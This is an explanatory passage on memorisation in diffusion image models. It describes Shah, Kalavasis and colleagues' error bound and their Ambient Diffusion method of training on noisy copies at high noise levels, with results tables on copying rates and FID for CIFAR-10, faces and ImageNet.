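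Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, adapt the theory to a denoiser at a fixed noise level. They prove that

error on new images ≥ error on kinds missing from the training set + r × error on kinds seen once

where r is about 1/n when many kinds are rare. Heavy noise makes r smaller because it hides the differences between kinds. A very noisy photograph of a lynx looks the same as one of a house cat, so the two merge into one common kind. The theory therefore gives a reason to memorise rare images at low noise but little reason at high noise. It does not prove that a network can do well without memorising at high noise, so Shah and colleagues tested this by experiment.

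Their method uses Ambient Diffusion, a technique for training on noisy data. Before training, they choose a noise level σ* and make one noisy copy of each image, y* = x + σ*ε. At noise levels below σ*, the network trains on clean images as usual. Above σ*, it sees only the noisy copies with further noise added, and never the clean images. It can still learn to estimate a clean image, because for a noisy image y at level σ the best estimate of y* is a blend:

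(1 − σ*²/σ²) x̂(y) + (σ*²/σ²) y

Training adjusts x̂ until this blend matches y* as closely as possible. For example, with σ* = 1 and σ = 2, the blend is three quarters x̂(y) and one quarter y. At high noise, where sampling determines a picture's layout, the network can then memorise only noisy copies of the training images, which are harder to store because noise has no pattern. At low noise, it can still learn fine detail from the clean images.

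Shah and colleagues trained models on small sets and counted a sample as a copy when its features were very close to those of a training image. They set the threshold separately for each dataset. The faces in the table come from FFHQ, a collection of portraits, and the ImageNet images are reduced in size.

| Data | Training images | Copies, standard | Copies, new method | FID, standard | FID, new method |
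|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43.4% | 26.3% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Faces | 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Faces | 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Faces | 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.42 | 6.46 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25.9% | 5.5% | 50.2 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 40.7 | 39.9 |

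Copying fell in every case, and the FID improved in all but one, where it was almost unchanged. Much of the copying in standard training on small sets is therefore unnecessary for image quality. Training only on noisy images reduced copying further, to 10.6% with 300 faces, but the FID rose to 27.9. The results are weaker evidence about large models, because the gain nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10 and faces with 3,000 images.

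The method also does not guarantee that the model won't copy. If the network fitted both parts of its training exactly, the sampler would reach a noisy copy of a training image at σ*, and the low-noise part would then recover the clean original unless σ* was very high. The method helps only if the network does not memorise the noisy copies, just as ordinary generalisation depends on a network not fitting the empirical score exactly.

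The method also does little to reduce copying linked to captions. When Shah and colleagues used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the average similarity between a sample and its nearest training image fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. An existing method that targets the influence of the text reduced it to 0.208, and adding the noisy-data training reduced it further to 0.192.
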